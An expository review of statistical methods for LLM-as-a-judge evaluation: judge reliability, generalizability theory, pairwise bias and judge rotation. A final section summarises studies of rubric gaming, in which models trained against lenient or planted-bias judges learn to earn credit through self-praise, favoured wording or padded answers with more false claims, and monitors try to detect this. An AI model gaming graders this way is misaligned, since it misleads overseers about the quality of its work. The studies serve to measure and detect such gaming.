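Evaluators often send uncertain cases to a person, which works best if they know which cases a judge finds hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether people and judges have trouble with the same cases. The data were 1,600 news summaries that eight people and 17 open-weight models had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They fitted one many-facet model to the people's ratings and another to the judges', then calculated

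hardness = average absolute difference between the ratings and the model's expected ratings

for each criterion of each summary.

People and model judges agreed moderately on quality, with a correlation of 0.37, but their hardness values correlated at only 0.145. When Cong and colleagues kept only the three experts and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness.

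The differences depended on the criterion. A case counted as hard if its hardness was above the group's median. By that definition, 75% of consistency ratings were hard for the judges and 51% for people, while for coherence the figures were 35% and 57%. The consistency result may not directly show that small models struggle to check a summary against an article, although that is plausible. The statistical model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria. Suppose a summary is fluent but false, and every rater gives it a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency. If the statistical model predicts a 3 on both, the hardness is 2 on each, even though all the raters agreed. High hardness can therefore mean that the criteria measure different things. Cong and colleagues interpret it as departure from the statistical model, which may have several causes.

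The low correlation may also be partly noise, since each human value averages only eight ratings, or three in the expert analysis. The exact figure of 0.145 may therefore be inaccurate, but the study still gives reason to doubt that judges' uncertainty can identify the cases people find hard.

### Grading skill as the trait

With correct grades available, difficulty can have a more direct meaning. In the earlier study of science answers, Cong and colleagues used a Rasch model in which the trait is the skill of the grader:

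log odds of a correct grade = skill of the grader − difficulty of the answer + effect of the question on this grader

The last term allows for a model that grades answers about circuits well but answers about plants badly. It works like the shared task effect for criteria in one report. For example, a question effect of 0.5 raises a 0.27 chance of a correct grade to 0.38.

Cong and colleagues checked the method by simulating grades from the fitted model and re-estimating its parameters from them. The new estimates correlated with the original ones at 0.998 or more for skill and about 0.90 for difficulty. When they split the 17 graders in the real data into two groups, the two sets of difficulty estimates correlated at 0.79. The skill estimates are more precise because they are based on thousands of answers, while each difficulty estimate is based on 17 grades.

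Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest answers to the hardest, which was almost inevitable because an answer counts as difficult when these same graders get it wrong. The differences between graders are more informative. On the second-hardest fifth of answers about electricity, OpenChat-3.5 was right 67% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B almost never. The rate at which each model's accuracy fell had a correlation of 0.84 between the two datasets, so it seems to be a fairly stable property of the model.

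Answers that were hard to grade tended to be less similar to the reference answer and to other students' answers. This matters for agents because they may solve a task in a way the rubric's author didn't expect. The estimate of a grader's skill treats all errors alike, so a grader that marks wrong answers as partly correct can have the same estimated skill as one that marks correct answers as partly correct, although the first gives too much credit and the second too little.

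### Before using a judge's scores

Evaluators should keep the judge's model version fixed, because even a minor update can shift its partial-credit scores. They should also fix the instructions, the order and grouping of the criteria, and the sampling settings. They should store the responses so that they can rescore them with a replacement if the provider retires the version. In Sunkavalli's data, scoring 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, would require about 100 essays.

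The evaluator also needs *anchor responses*, which people have scored, to set the level of the scale. On essays that Sunkavalli held back for testing, the judges' typical error was 191 points before correction. Correcting each judge's average using ten anchors reduced the error to 167, and using 100 reduced it to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which no correction to the average can remove. This disagreement matters most near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction, it still wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

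For yes-or-no criteria, the anchors should provide false acceptance and false rejection rates for each criterion, because a total doesn't show which criteria a judge gets wrong. Zhu's judge, for example, erred on 14.4% of verdicts for the first criterion on each list, compared with 4.7% overall.

Even a constant error rate affects systems unequally. If a weak system really meets a criterion in 20% of its reports, a judge with the error rates of Zhu's (10.4% false acceptance and 0.1% false rejection) will accept it in 28%. For a strong system that meets it in 90%, the judge will accept it in 91%. The true gap of 70 percentage points shrinks to 63. With known error rates, an evaluator can undo this:

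corrected rate = (accepted rate − false acceptance) / (1 − false acceptance − false rejection)

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates, and estimating the false-acceptance rate requires responses that fail the criterion. If 95 of 100 anchor responses meet the criterion, only five can be used to detect false acceptances. A judge that correctly rejects all five could still have a false-acceptance rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. Evaluators should include enough flawed responses for each criterion, preferably from systems similar to those they will test, because a judge that catches an omission in a clumsy response may miss the same omission in a polished one.

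## How many tasks, judges and repeats a reliable score needs

Anchor responses can correct a judge's average, but they don't show whether another judge would rank the systems the same way, or whether 30 tasks are enough to separate two systems. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, addresses both questions. It estimates how much each source contributes to the variance in scores, then uses those estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of tasks and judges.

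### Splitting the variance

Suppose two judges score many reports by systems A and B on a scale from 0 to 5. Judge 1 gives A an average of 3.6 and B an average of 3.2, while judge 2 gives them 2.9 and 3.1. Judge 2 is more severe, but severity alone would lower both systems' scores equally and leave A ahead by 0.4, whereas judge 2 puts B ahead by 0.2. This disagreement about which system is better is an *interaction* between system and judge.

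Generalizability theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + system + task + judge + system×task + system×judge + task×judge + system×task×judge + repeat noise

Here × marks an interaction, not multiplication. Each term after the average has its own variance, called a *variance component*. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the classic version for essays, with people in place of systems and no repeats. That version has seven components instead of eight, because a study without repeats can't separate the last two terms.

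If every system attempts the same tasks and faces the same judges, a hard task or a severe judge affects all of them alike and leaves the ranking unchanged. Only the interactions with the system and the repeat noise count as error. Writing V for the variance of a term,

error variance = V(system×task) / tasks + V(system×judge) / judges + V(system×task×judge) / (tasks · judges) + V(repeat noise) / (tasks · judges · repeats)

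reliability = V(system) / (V(system) + error variance)

An evaluator who compares scores with a fixed pass mark must also count the variance from tasks, judges and their interaction as error.

The number of tasks does not appear under V(system×judge). With a single judge, adding tasks shrinks every other error term towards zero but leaves this one unchanged, so reliability can't exceed

V(system) / (V(system) + V(system×judge))

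### The single-judge ceiling

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this ceiling with about 350,000 judgments. It tested 42 systems (14 language models, each with three prompt configurations) on questions from three public chat benchmarks. Nine judges each scored every answer three times, from 0 to 5, under one general rubric. The paper is a single-author preprint whose data are available only on request, so other researchers can't readily check its figures.

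The table shows the components for MT-Bench. Anand reports three of them directly. The system×judge value follows from the reported ceiling, and the repeat noise is a rough estimate from the reported reliability.

| Component | Variance on MT-Bench | What reduces its effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | 0.044 | (this is the signal) |
| System×task | 0.286 | More tasks |
| System×judge | 0.029 | More judges |
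| System×task×judge | 0.267 | More tasks or judges |
| Repeat noise | about 0.10 | More tasks, judges or repeats |

With one judge and unlimited tasks, reliability is 0.044 / (0.044 + 0.029), or 0.600. A second judge halves the system×judge term (0.029) and raises the limit to 0.75. A third raises it to 0.82, above the conventional standard of 0.80.

With only 30 tasks, however, Anand needs 25 judges to reach 0.80. The system×task term is then 0.286 / 30, or 0.0095, which limits reliability to 0.82 however many judges there are. To reach 0.80, error from the judges can lower reliability by only about 0.02.

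The figure of 25 therefore reflects the shortage of tasks as much as it reflects the judges. With three repeats, that design takes 2,250 judgments per system. With the components above, 60 tasks with six judges and no repeats also reach 0.80, but need only 360 judgments. This result undermines Anand's general advice to add judges before tasks, but it agrees with Anand's own calculation of the best way to divide 360 judgments.

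For a fixed number of judgments, the product of the system×task and system×judge error terms is also fixed, so their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. The best ratio of tasks to judges is therefore roughly the ratio of the system×task variance component to the system×judge component, which is about ten to one here.

The ceiling also depends on which judges the evaluator considers acceptable. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge. Removing those three raises every ceiling.

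| Task set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Smallest detectable difference, nine-judge panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.58 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 0.71 |
| Tasks that Anand chose to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1.24 |

Anand concludes that one current judge still can't reach 0.80 on MT-Bench. But the estimate of 0.798 has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true value could be above or below 0.80.

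Reliability also depends on which systems are compared. On MT-Bench, the ceiling on reliability with nine judges falls from 0.600 to 0.404 when the evaluator measures differences between the 14 models instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt. Among ten of the strongest models, differences between systems make up only 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores. A reliability figure is therefore uninformative unless the evaluator also names the judges and the systems.

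### Detectable differences

For someone comparing two systems, the size of difference that a benchmark can detect is often more useful than its reliability. Anand calculates

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The last column of the table above gives the detectable difference for 30 tasks, one judge and one repeat, which ranges from 0.58 to 1.24 points on the 0–5 scale. The formula doesn't include V(system), which is hard to estimate from a few dozen systems. Anand's interval for the detectable difference extends only about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval for V(system) is wider than the estimate itself.

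If two systems truly differ by 0.63 on MT-Bench, the "detectable" threshold, the observed difference will exceed 0.63 only half the time. The true difference would need to be about 0.90 for an 80% chance of detection.

Anand also collected improvements that papers claimed on judged benchmarks. For the 60 that could be converted to a 0–5 scale, the median was 0.28 points, below all four values in the table. Seventeen of the 60 were on MT-Bench, and all 17 were smaller than the 0.54 points that one judge could detect with the benchmark's full 80 questions.

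These comparisons probably overstate the problem. The formula assumes that the two systems are unrelated, but papers often compare a model with a modified version of itself. A judge that favours the model's style would raise both versions' scores, so much of the system×judge error would cancel. The thresholds also come from the nine-judge panel and a general rubric. They are a good reason to distrust a claimed gain of 0.1 scored by one judge, but they don't show that most published improvements aren't real.

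### Changing the question put to the judge

Improving the scoring protocol can raise reliability as much as adding judges. Anand rescored answers to MT-Bench questions using the benchmark's own instructions, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, questions and eight judges that both protocols shared, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The highest reliability possible with one judge rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 with 30 tasks and three repeats fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed the instructions, scale and reference answers together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

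When the target reliability is near the ceiling, small changes in the target or in the estimated ceiling greatly change the number of tasks required. With one judge and MT-Bench's own protocol, a reliability of 0.75 requires 77 tasks and 0.78 requires 209. Before Anand matched the two datasets, the estimated ceiling was 0.804 and 860 tasks were enough to reach 0.80. After the matching, no number of tasks was enough to reach 0.80.

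Judges can also choose the better of two responses (*pairwise* scoring) instead of scoring each one separately (*pointwise* scoring). Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 tasks, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. Incomplete data reduced the analysis to 11 systems and 19 tasks, and the single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000.

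Pairwise scoring is also biased by the order in which the judge sees the systems. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first than when the judge saw it second, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Always showing a system first therefore raises its win rate by 4.3 points over the average of both orders, which is a large part of the 7.0-point median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates. Evaluators should run both orders.

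Even with a ceiling of 0.986, the smallest difference that one judge could detect with both orders and 500 tasks was 10.1 points, and 70% of the published improvements fell below the threshold for their benchmark. Anand blames the limited number of tasks, not the ceiling, but the reported variance components suggest that most of the 10.1 points comes from judges disagreeing about systems. V(system×judge) is 0.0011, so even with unlimited tasks the threshold would be 1.96 × √(2 × 0.0011), or 9.2 points.

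As with the 0.7 cutoff for judges, the spread matters: these systems were very unequal, with win rates from 10% to 87%. If their true win rates had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same disagreement between judges would limit reliability to 0.45. (The estimate of 0.0011 is itself rough.)

Irrelevant features may also sway judges more when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of MT-Bench responses and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. Four open-weight judges switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of pairwise comparisons but only 9% of comparisons based on separate scores. On another set of responses, matched for how well they followed instructions, the same judges gave equal scores 85 to 93% of the time but declared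 a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Pairwise scoring seems better at ranking very unequal systems, while pointwise scoring is less likely to favor one response because of an irrelevant difference.

### Repeats and cached replies

An evaluator can repeat a judgment by asking the judge to score the same response again, or repeat an attempt by asking the system for a new response. Repeated judgments are usually a poor use of money. With the MT-Bench variance components, having one judge score each of 30 responses ten times instead of once raises reliability from 0.46 to 0.48. Adding a task reduces the repeat noise just as well as repeating the judgments, and also reduces the system×task term.

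Collecting more responses improves a score's reliability more than regrading the same responses. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three responses from each model to every question and graded each response three times. For every model, the standard deviation of scores was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large between responses as between gradings, which makes the variance roughly 3 to 10 times as large.

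Repeated judgments are more useful when a single close verdict matters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. For one pair, 56% did, which was possible because judges could also declare a tie. Some of this variation came from the order of the responses, which changed between trials. It took 11 trials for the most common verdict to match that of all 50 trials 95% of the time.

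Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next word, reduced the inconsistency in that study but didn't eliminate it. Perfect consistency may therefore be a sign of a technical fault. Anand sent requests through a gateway that stored each reply and returned it whenever an identical request arrived. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies, so the measured repeat noise was zero even though the judge hadn't rescored anything. Anand noticed because the copies had the same reply identifiers as the originals. Evaluators should log these identifiers and turn off such caching before measuring consistency.

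### Rotating the judges

Using several judges needn't cost more than using one. *CyclicJudge* (Ziyi Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating through a panel of judges, with only one judge scoring each response. If five judges share 80 tasks, each scores 16 of them. Each judge's average leniency or severity relative to the panel then cancels out of the final average. The tasks must be in random order, or one judge might get all the coding questions.

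To test the method, Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and judge the answers. They estimated the variance components separately for each model, so the judge component includes both differences in the judges' general severity and any preference for or against that model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest model, the variance was 1.530 between questions, 0.266 between responses to the same question, 0.947 between judges and 1.486 for everything else. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, these were 0.393, zero, 0.427 and 0.830.

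The table shows what these figures imply for Qwen's average score with five judgments on each of the 80 questions.

| Use of the five judgments | Calculation | Error variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge scores five responses | 0.947 + (0.266 + 1.486) / 400 | 0.951 |
| Five judges score one response | (5 × 0.266 + 1.486) / 400 | 0.0070 |
| A random judge scores each of five responses | (0.266 + 0.947 + 1.486) / 400 | 0.0067 |
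| Five judges take turns on five responses | (0.266 + 1.486) / 400 | 0.0044 |

Most of the gain comes from using more than one judge, and rotation adds a smaller gain. These figures treat the 80 questions as fixed. If the questions are a sample from a larger set, the variance between them adds 1.530 / 80, or 0.019, to every row, which is far more than rotation removes.

Rotation also made the ranking more stable. In repeated samples with five judgments per question, a single judge picked a different winner from the full panel 51% of the time. The rate was 33% with random judges, 27% when all five judges scored each response and 20% with rotation. With 50 judgments per question, the rate fell to 0.2% with rotation but was still about half with a single judge. These rates measure disagreement with the panel's average, not with a set of correct scores.

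### Beyond the tasks tested

Whether differences between tasks count as error depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a system's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all the questions the benchmark could have included.

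Suppose a system always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the rest. One run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. But if the questions are a random sample, the estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which repeats cannot reduce. If the system instead has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, one run gives a standard error of 5 points for both accuracies, and averaging ten runs reduces both to 1.6. Adding questions reduces the error from question sampling as well as the error from inconsistent answers, whereas repeats reduce only the latter.

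Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks of questions with known answers. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

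The report recommends *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty while treating the questions as a random sample. When their assumptions hold, they give narrower intervals than plain averages. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but when a question was repeated, their answers were more consistent on the task about data tables than on the one about logical validity. The results generalize only to similar questions, so a benchmark of tidy spreadsheets can't support a claim about messy ones, even if its intervals are wide.

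Confidence intervals can also be too narrow when they rely on a single judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used matches between chat models to simulate 95% intervals from one judge with one set of instructions. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over three judges and five wordings of the instructions. Adding matches made coverage worse because the intervals narrowed around one judge's opinion. An evaluator who will always use the same judges can treat them as fixed and report a narrower interval, but the result then applies only to those judges.

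### Choosing the numbers

The evaluator should begin by deciding what the score is for. Ranking systems, checking a pass mark and describing performance on one fixed benchmark involve different error terms. On a safety benchmark where the aim was to estimate the overall level of safety, Messing found that differences in the judges' average severity made up 43.8% of the error variance. A shared severity would not have affected a ranking at all. (Messing's model leaves out the system×judge interaction, so it can't be used to find the single-judge ceiling.)

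The next step is a pilot study in which every judge scores every system on every task. Judges also score some attempts more than once, and systems attempt some tasks again. The systems should be about as similar to one another as those in the main study. If only one judge is available, the pilot can vary the wording of the judge's instructions instead, as Zhu recommends.

A pilot needs several judges because the system×judge component is hard to estimate. With eight systems and four judges, its true value could be about twice the estimate, even with unlimited tasks. With two judges, it could be four times as large as the estimate. The judges should also come from different providers. In Anand's data, open-weight judges from different model families disagreed roughly twice as much as judges from the same family, and one model reached through two providers behaved almost like a single judge.

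A statistics program then estimates the components by comparing averages across systems, tasks and judges. Estimates of small components can come out negative, and analysts usually report these as zero. A zero reported this way means that the component was too small to measure, not that it is absent.

An evaluator who has the components can compare designs before paying for them. The table uses the MT-Bench components as if they were pilot results.

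| Design | Responses per system | Judgments per system | Reliability | Smallest detectable difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 tasks, one judge | 60 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 10 tasks, six judges score each | 10 | 60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 60 tasks, six judges in rotation | 60 | 60 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 30 tasks, four judges score each | 30 | 120 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 60 tasks, six judges score each | 60 | 360 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

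Rotation is the best use of 60 judgments, provided the same judge scores a given task for every system. It needs 60 responses, though, and an agent may take hours to produce each one. If a response takes much more time or money to produce than to judge, it makes sense to have several judges score each one.

Halving the detectable difference requires four times as many tasks and four times as many judges. If every judge scores every response, that means 16 times as many judgments. The evaluator may also run out of distinct models to use as judges. Improving the rubric or adding reference answers may then be the only practical option.

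Anchor responses still need a share of the budget. On a set of news summaries, Anand increased the design from ten tasks and one judge to 50 tasks and nine judges, and reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with three experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and the last few enlargements didn't improve it.

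## Systems trained to satisfy the rubric

Adding tasks and judges makes a score more reliable when the judges' errors are unrelated to what the system has learned. Training a system on rubric scores can make them related. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores each one, and the training program makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more probable. Over many rounds, the model learns to produce whatever earns credit, whether or not the work is better.

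### What counts as gaming

*Rubric gaming* is earning rubric credit in ways that don't improve the work the rubric is meant to assess. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, since training reinforces habits that score well whether or not the model represents them as tricks.

Gaming can occur because the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. If a rubric for the sales report requires the summary to name the largest change, a careless judge might accept a summary that discusses changes in general. A summary might also name the largest change correctly but surround it with a page of doubtful claims that no criterion covers. A better judge would correct only the first problem.

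Several other things can look like gaming in a table of scores.

| Case | Does the report meet the criterion? | Is the report better for it? | What happens on new tasks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest partial success | Yes | Yes | The agent will probably meet similar criteria |
| Judge noise | No | No | The judge makes the same kinds of error for any system |
| Memorised answer | Yes | Yes | The agent loses its advantage |
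| Gaming a judge's mistakes | No | No | The credit continues while the judge makes those mistakes |
| Gaming a gap in the rubric | Yes | No | The credit continues under rubrics with the same gap |

One wrongly credited response isn't enough to tell whether the judge was noisy or the system had learned to exploit the judge. If the judge wrongly credits 10% of criteria both before and after training, those errors are noise, but if the rate rises to 30% because the system's responses have changed, the increase is gaming.

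### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured such a change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, which the judge could see and the model couldn't. The reward was

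reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

All the weights in these data were positive, so the reward was simply the weighted fraction of criteria met.

In each domain they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same. A *reference panel* of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses on the same rubrics but had no influence on the training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited and hadn't credited 25 steps earlier, and calculated

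exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion counts as exploited only if every panel member rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with a weight of 5, the rate is 50%.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
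| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising long after the panel's reward had stopped. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36. The model therefore learned to meet more of the criteria, and for a while it was both improving and gaming the rubric. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel rewards in medicine, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

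The exploitation rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise even when the number of wrong credits stays the same. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 39 new criteria at every check. If it also rightly credits 61, the rate is 39%. If genuine improvement slows and the right credits fall to 21, the rate is 65%. The stalled panel reward is therefore an important part of the evidence that the training had gone wrong.

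The flat rates under the strong judge are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces gaming without eliminating it, but ordinary judge errors would also produce a rate that doesn't grow with training.

### Was the panel right?

Mahmoud and colleagues don't treat the panel as ground truth. They compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 graded criteria in each domain, and the members' macro F1 ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. When the judge and the panel disagreed, either could have been right.

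The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, though GPT-4o-mini was only a few points further from the experts, at 76.3 and 74.5. The expert comparison also used responses from older models, none trained against these judges, so it does not show how well the panel grades responses that training has shaped to look acceptable. Requiring all three panel members to reject a criterion makes the rate conservative, but all three may make the same mistake.

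HealthBench provided a check with different prompts, rubrics written by physicians and another judge, GPT-4.1. The untrained model scored 0.214 on a sample of 1,000 conversations. Training in medicine with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450. This erased about a fifth of the gain (the paper reports a quarter, but its own scores give 19%). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. The later part of the weak-judge training therefore did measurable harm on an outside benchmark. Each configuration was trained only once, so the decline might begin at a different step in another run.

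The study also includes a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. The researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions, collected its responses, and compared the probabilities the same model assigned to those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, while the training judge's reward gave no such signal. The measure can't reveal faults in the rubric itself, because it uses responses written to the rubric as its target.

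### How the judges were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described the structural reason for each error, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three types.

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a response that met only some of them. An example would be a chart that matches the totals but has unlabelled axes, when the criterion asks for both.
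- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response had only implied, or accepted a claim without the explanation that the criterion required.
- In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, and the judge didn't check for the specific claim.

All three are errors of leniency, as were nearly all the errors of Zhu's judge. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types hardly differed between judges or domains, and training barely changed them. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that rubric grading in general has these weaknesses. That is plausible, but a language model sorted the errors into broad categories, which could hide subtle differences in how the judges fail.

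Whether a criterion has several parts depends partly on how the rubric's author wrote it. Splitting "labelled axes and correct totals" into two criteria prevents a system from getting full credit for both when it has done only one.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

For their second main result, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model on 500 prompts. The three judges preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't.

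They also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of wording, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the response to be free of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should include much more easily than all the ways an answer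 might mislead or ramble.

This explanation rests on correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics that gave more weight to errors, which would have tested it. Their figures on individual claims also complicate the explanation. For a given prompt, responses that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to include more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were false was unrelated to how many of those criteria they met (−0.01). The longer responses seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

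The judges without the rubric also had instructions to rate conciseness and relevance, to pay special attention to factual errors, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short accurate answer. These instructions were in effect a second rubric, which penalised what the first one overlooked. Training therefore improved the model by one reasonable standard and made it worse by another. Many patients would probably also prefer a shorter and more accurate answer, but nobody asked patients or doctors to compare the two models.

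### Planting a known bias

In an ordinary training run, researchers can't see how much of a rising score is gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the flaw themselves. They start from a simple model of a judge:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

They define gaming as a rise in the average bias while true quality stays level or falls. This definition is stricter than the one above because it excludes a system that improves while also gaming the judge.

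To make the bias visible, they used two copies of one judge model, Qwen3.5-27B. One graded responses by the rubric. The other only checked whether a response had some irrelevant feature, and the training score was

training score = rubric judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

A mediocre response that scores 0.5 and gets the 0.5 bonus for a planted feature beats a very good response that scores 0.9 without it. The planted features were certain words, a warm closing tone, praise of the response's own quality, and a fixed layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of gaming to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses.

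| Dataset | Planted feature | Early odds ratio | Start of gaming (step) | Best detector's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

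The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among good and poor responses in the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means it was rarer in the good ones. Gaming generally began earlier in runs with a higher ratio (rank correlation −0.83 over six runs). Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good responses also reinforces any feature that tends to accompany those responses, so the model comes across the bonus sooner. Six runs are few, but if this explanation is right, rubric writers may find that the features easiest to exploit are the ones that good work usually has.

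The habit then seemed to spread faster when the feature was easier for the model to produce. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words, tone and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts, but the layout in only 66%. The layout was also the slowest to spread.

Gaming the rubric lowered the models' HealthBench scores, though not always below the untrained model's. The untrained model scored 42.8, and a model trained without any planted bias scored 47.4. The models that learned the favoured words and tone scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they still gained a little from training, but the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of responses, the scores of some gaming models barely fell, perhaps because the judge rewarded the same features.

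In this study, "true quality" is the rubric judge's score, and that judge has its own biases. Two of the researchers graded a sample of the responses, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is accurate enough to detect a bonus of 0.5, but natural biases may be smaller, and several may operate together.

### Finding the start from the training log

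The last column of the table comes from an agent that Wang and colleagues built to read training logs. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores at each step, but not to the planted bias or the separate parts of the score. It compared early responses with late ones, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and then searched the steps in between. It found gaming in all six runs. Its estimates of the step were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the layout run, where the behavior spread gradually.

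General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also found all six, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. Simpler monitors, which read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps and judged each step separately, missed three of the six. A polite closing looks harmless in any one response and becomes suspicious only once most responses have one.

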